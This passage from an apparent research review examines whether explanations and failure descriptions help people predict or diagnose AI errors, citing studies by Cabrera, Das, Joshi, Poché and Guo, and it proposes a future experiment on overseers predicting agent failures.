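Ratings were just as unreliable in Hase and Bansal's study. Explanations that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings, including 5.1 out of 7 on the income data, where they raised the accuracy of people's predictions by only 0.3 points. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People's ratings of a description are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it improves their predictions.

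### Warning people about an AI's weak spots

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) showed people warnings very close to failure descriptions, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Their 225 online participants checked hotel reviews for fakes, labelled satellite images or identified birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and the warnings.

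The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its errors. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 from one weak category and 1 of 5 from another. For birds, the two weak categories were pairs of similar wrens and similar woodpeckers.

On the reviews and the birds, people who had the AI with warnings did better than people working alone. They did not do significantly better overall on any task than people who had the AI without warnings. On the satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

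The warnings reliably helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak categories, the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warnings removed that disadvantage. On the reviews, most of the gain over working alone came from ordinary items, where people accepted the AI's good answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that warnings made people rely more on the AI elsewhere, but the two groups with an AI did not differ significantly there.

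Participants judging the reviews also missed much of the benefit the warnings could have provided. Each review was either fake or genuine, so they could have reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared and accepted it otherwise. This would have given 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 73%, and the average participant scored below that even with warnings.

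The warnings were also easier to use than a real failure description. They were true by design and appeared beside the items they applied to, so nobody had to remember them or recognise which items belonged to the category. The experiment measured whether people corrected wrong answers and how much they liked the AI. Warnings made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

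### Naming the cause and the fix

Results look better when people only have to diagnose a failure that has already happened. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) used a simulated robot that had to carry objects from a table to a kitchen counter. They analysed results from 70 non-experts, after excluding ten who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help. Participants first saw six failures without explanations. They then saw twelve more, for which one group still had no explanations and four groups received different kinds of explanation.

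The simplest explanation named only the failed action, such as the robot being unable to find the object. Others added the reason (the object was hidden from view), the last successful action, or both. People who received the reason improved more at naming the cause than those who received only the failed action or no explanation. They also improved more at choosing a fix than people who received no explanation. Adding the last successful action seemed to help too, and people who received both additions did best overall.

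Such explanations are useful to someone standing beside a stuck robot. But "the object is hidden from view" practically gives people the answer when they are asked about the cause. The study measured only repair, because Das and colleagues didn't ask people to look at a new scene and predict whether the robot would get stuck.

In a second study, with 41 participants, a neural network generated the explanations for failures in an office it had not been trained on. On average, networks of this design produced exactly the right explanation or action description 82% of the time. Participants did about as well with the generated explanations as with handwritten ones, but each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

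Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, reports similar gains for language-model agents. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each examined three failed runs by a coding agent. They had only the raw record for one run. For another, they also had an explanation from a general-purpose language model of their choice. For the third, they had a structured report with a diagram, a diagnosis and recommended fixes.

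| Measure | Raw record | General language model | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause, others | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Quality of proposed fix, developers (out of 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Quality of proposed fix, others (out of 5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Developers also took less time with the report (3.0 minutes) than with the raw record (8.4 minutes). The report contained both a diagnosis and recommended fixes, so some of the gain probably came from people repeating what they had read.

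There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Each person saw one failure per condition, so if answers were scored right or wrong, every percentage for a group of ten would be a multiple of 10. Some aren't, so the scores must include some form of partial credit. According to the abstract, people proposed correct fixes with 73% higher accuracy than with raw records, but the fix ratings in the table are 65% higher for developers and 171% higher for the others. Like the robot study, this one measured repair, not whether people could predict the agent's next failure.

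### Language models in place of people

Human studies are slow and expensive. Arora and colleagues' experiment cost about $4,000. ConSim, a method that Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, introduced for testing concept explanations, has a language model play the participant instead. They ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Each test has three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each of the classifier's answers.
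2. It sees example texts with the classifier's answers and, in some versions, the concepts that influenced each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without explanations. Its score is the share it gets right.

The classifiers sorted short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. Describing a concept by listing the five words that activated it most strongly worked better than choosing a label from a list of concepts written by another language model.

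Non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents each activation as a sum of a few non-negative parts, ranked first among the methods for extracting concepts. Sparse autoencoders also did well, but two older methods did worse overall than giving no explanation. Two other language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, produced similar rankings on a smaller set of tests.

The explanations made no detectable difference when the language model was given the class names. Poché and colleagues think it classified the texts itself, without using the concepts. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", the model could no longer do this, and the explanations helped. With real names, a model that solves the task itself can correctly predict most of the outputs of a mostly accurate classifier and still predict none of its failures.

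ConSim can cheaply screen out methods that don't help even a language model. It can also show that an explanation contains information some reader can use, but not that people would use it. A language model can consult a 2,000-token prompt throughout the test, while some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering the examples. The tests that hide class names also differ from an overseer's situation, since overseers usually know the names.

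Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that people would produce the same ranking. Agreement between three language models is weak evidence that they would, because the models may share biases that people don't have. More capable models might predict classifiers' outputs better without making predictions any more like those of human readers.

### What a description adds to what a person already knows

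An accurate description can still be useless to an overseer who has already noticed the pattern. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a test that accounts for this. It starts with a decision, a payoff for each possible outcome and an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information occurs with each outcome.

An overseer must decide whether to stop each of the 100 runs of the robot arm that fails under glare. A decision is right if it stops a run that would fail or allows one that would succeed. The overseer has already noticed that the arm has trouble with transparent objects and stops every run that involves one.

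| Information available to the ideal decision-maker | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Only the overall failure rate of 40% | 60% |
| The overseer's own decision | 80% |
| The overseer's decision and "the arm fails on transparent objects" | 80% |
| The overseer's decision and "the arm fails when glare falls on the object" | 100% |

By itself, the description about transparency would raise right decisions from 60% to 80%. It adds nothing to this overseer's own decisions, whereas the description about glare adds 20 points. Guo and colleagues write the added value as

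R(A, Z) − R(A)

where A is the person's unaided decision, Z is the explanation and R is the best average payoff anyone could achieve with that information. They estimate this before giving anyone the explanation, by first recording the decisions people make without it.

Measuring a description's actual benefit, called its behavioural value, requires an experiment with people. If overseers made the right decision in 80% of runs without the glare description and 88% with it, its behavioural value would be 8 points. They would be getting less than half of the possible 20-point benefit.

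Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the model's answer can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. In the example, the glare is visible in the camera image, so an ideal reader of images would not need the description, but explanations help people because people miss things. An explanation can also direct attention to useful information that it doesn't contain, so it can help even when its added value is low.

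These quantities are hard to estimate for images and text. If every recorded image is unique, a lookup table can make perfect decisions on the recorded cases and fail on new ones. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar inputs and check the estimates on held-out cases.

They applied the test to two earlier human studies. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 points and similar examples by 8, but randomly highlighted words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may have had little to do with the explanations' content. In the second, people judged the sentiment of product reviews, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. This result was predictable because, according to the test, most of those explanations added almost nothing to the decisions people already made.

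A third application used features from a sparse autoencoder to help a judge decide whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human judge. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal judge would need, but showing Qwen three features raised its accuracy by only 2 points, and showing it five raised it by 4. The experiment doesn't show whether a person would make better use of the features.

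### The experiment that is still missing

No study published in 2026 or earlier appears to have asked overseers to predict an agent's failures from descriptions in human concepts. Such a study could use existing recordings. Participants could watch runs up to a fixed step and estimate the chance that each will fail. The runs should include successful and failed attempts at the same tasks, so participants can't score well just by recognising hard tasks.

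One group would receive the failure description, and another only the agent's past failure rate on each task. A third would watch recordings of earlier failures, since video worked best for the game agents. A fourth would receive a description of a different failure, to test whether any plausible text makes people more careful. Participants could keep the description in view throughout, because a general rule doesn't reveal how a particular run ends.

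The study would have to be larger than most of those above. Each group would need to make about 350 independent predictions for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 60% to 70%. More would be needed if each person made several predictions, because those would not be independent.

Participants should also mark whether the description applies to each run. If they get this wrong, the description needs concepts that are easier to recognise. If they get it right but still predict failures badly, either the description is a poor predictor of failure or they aren't using it.
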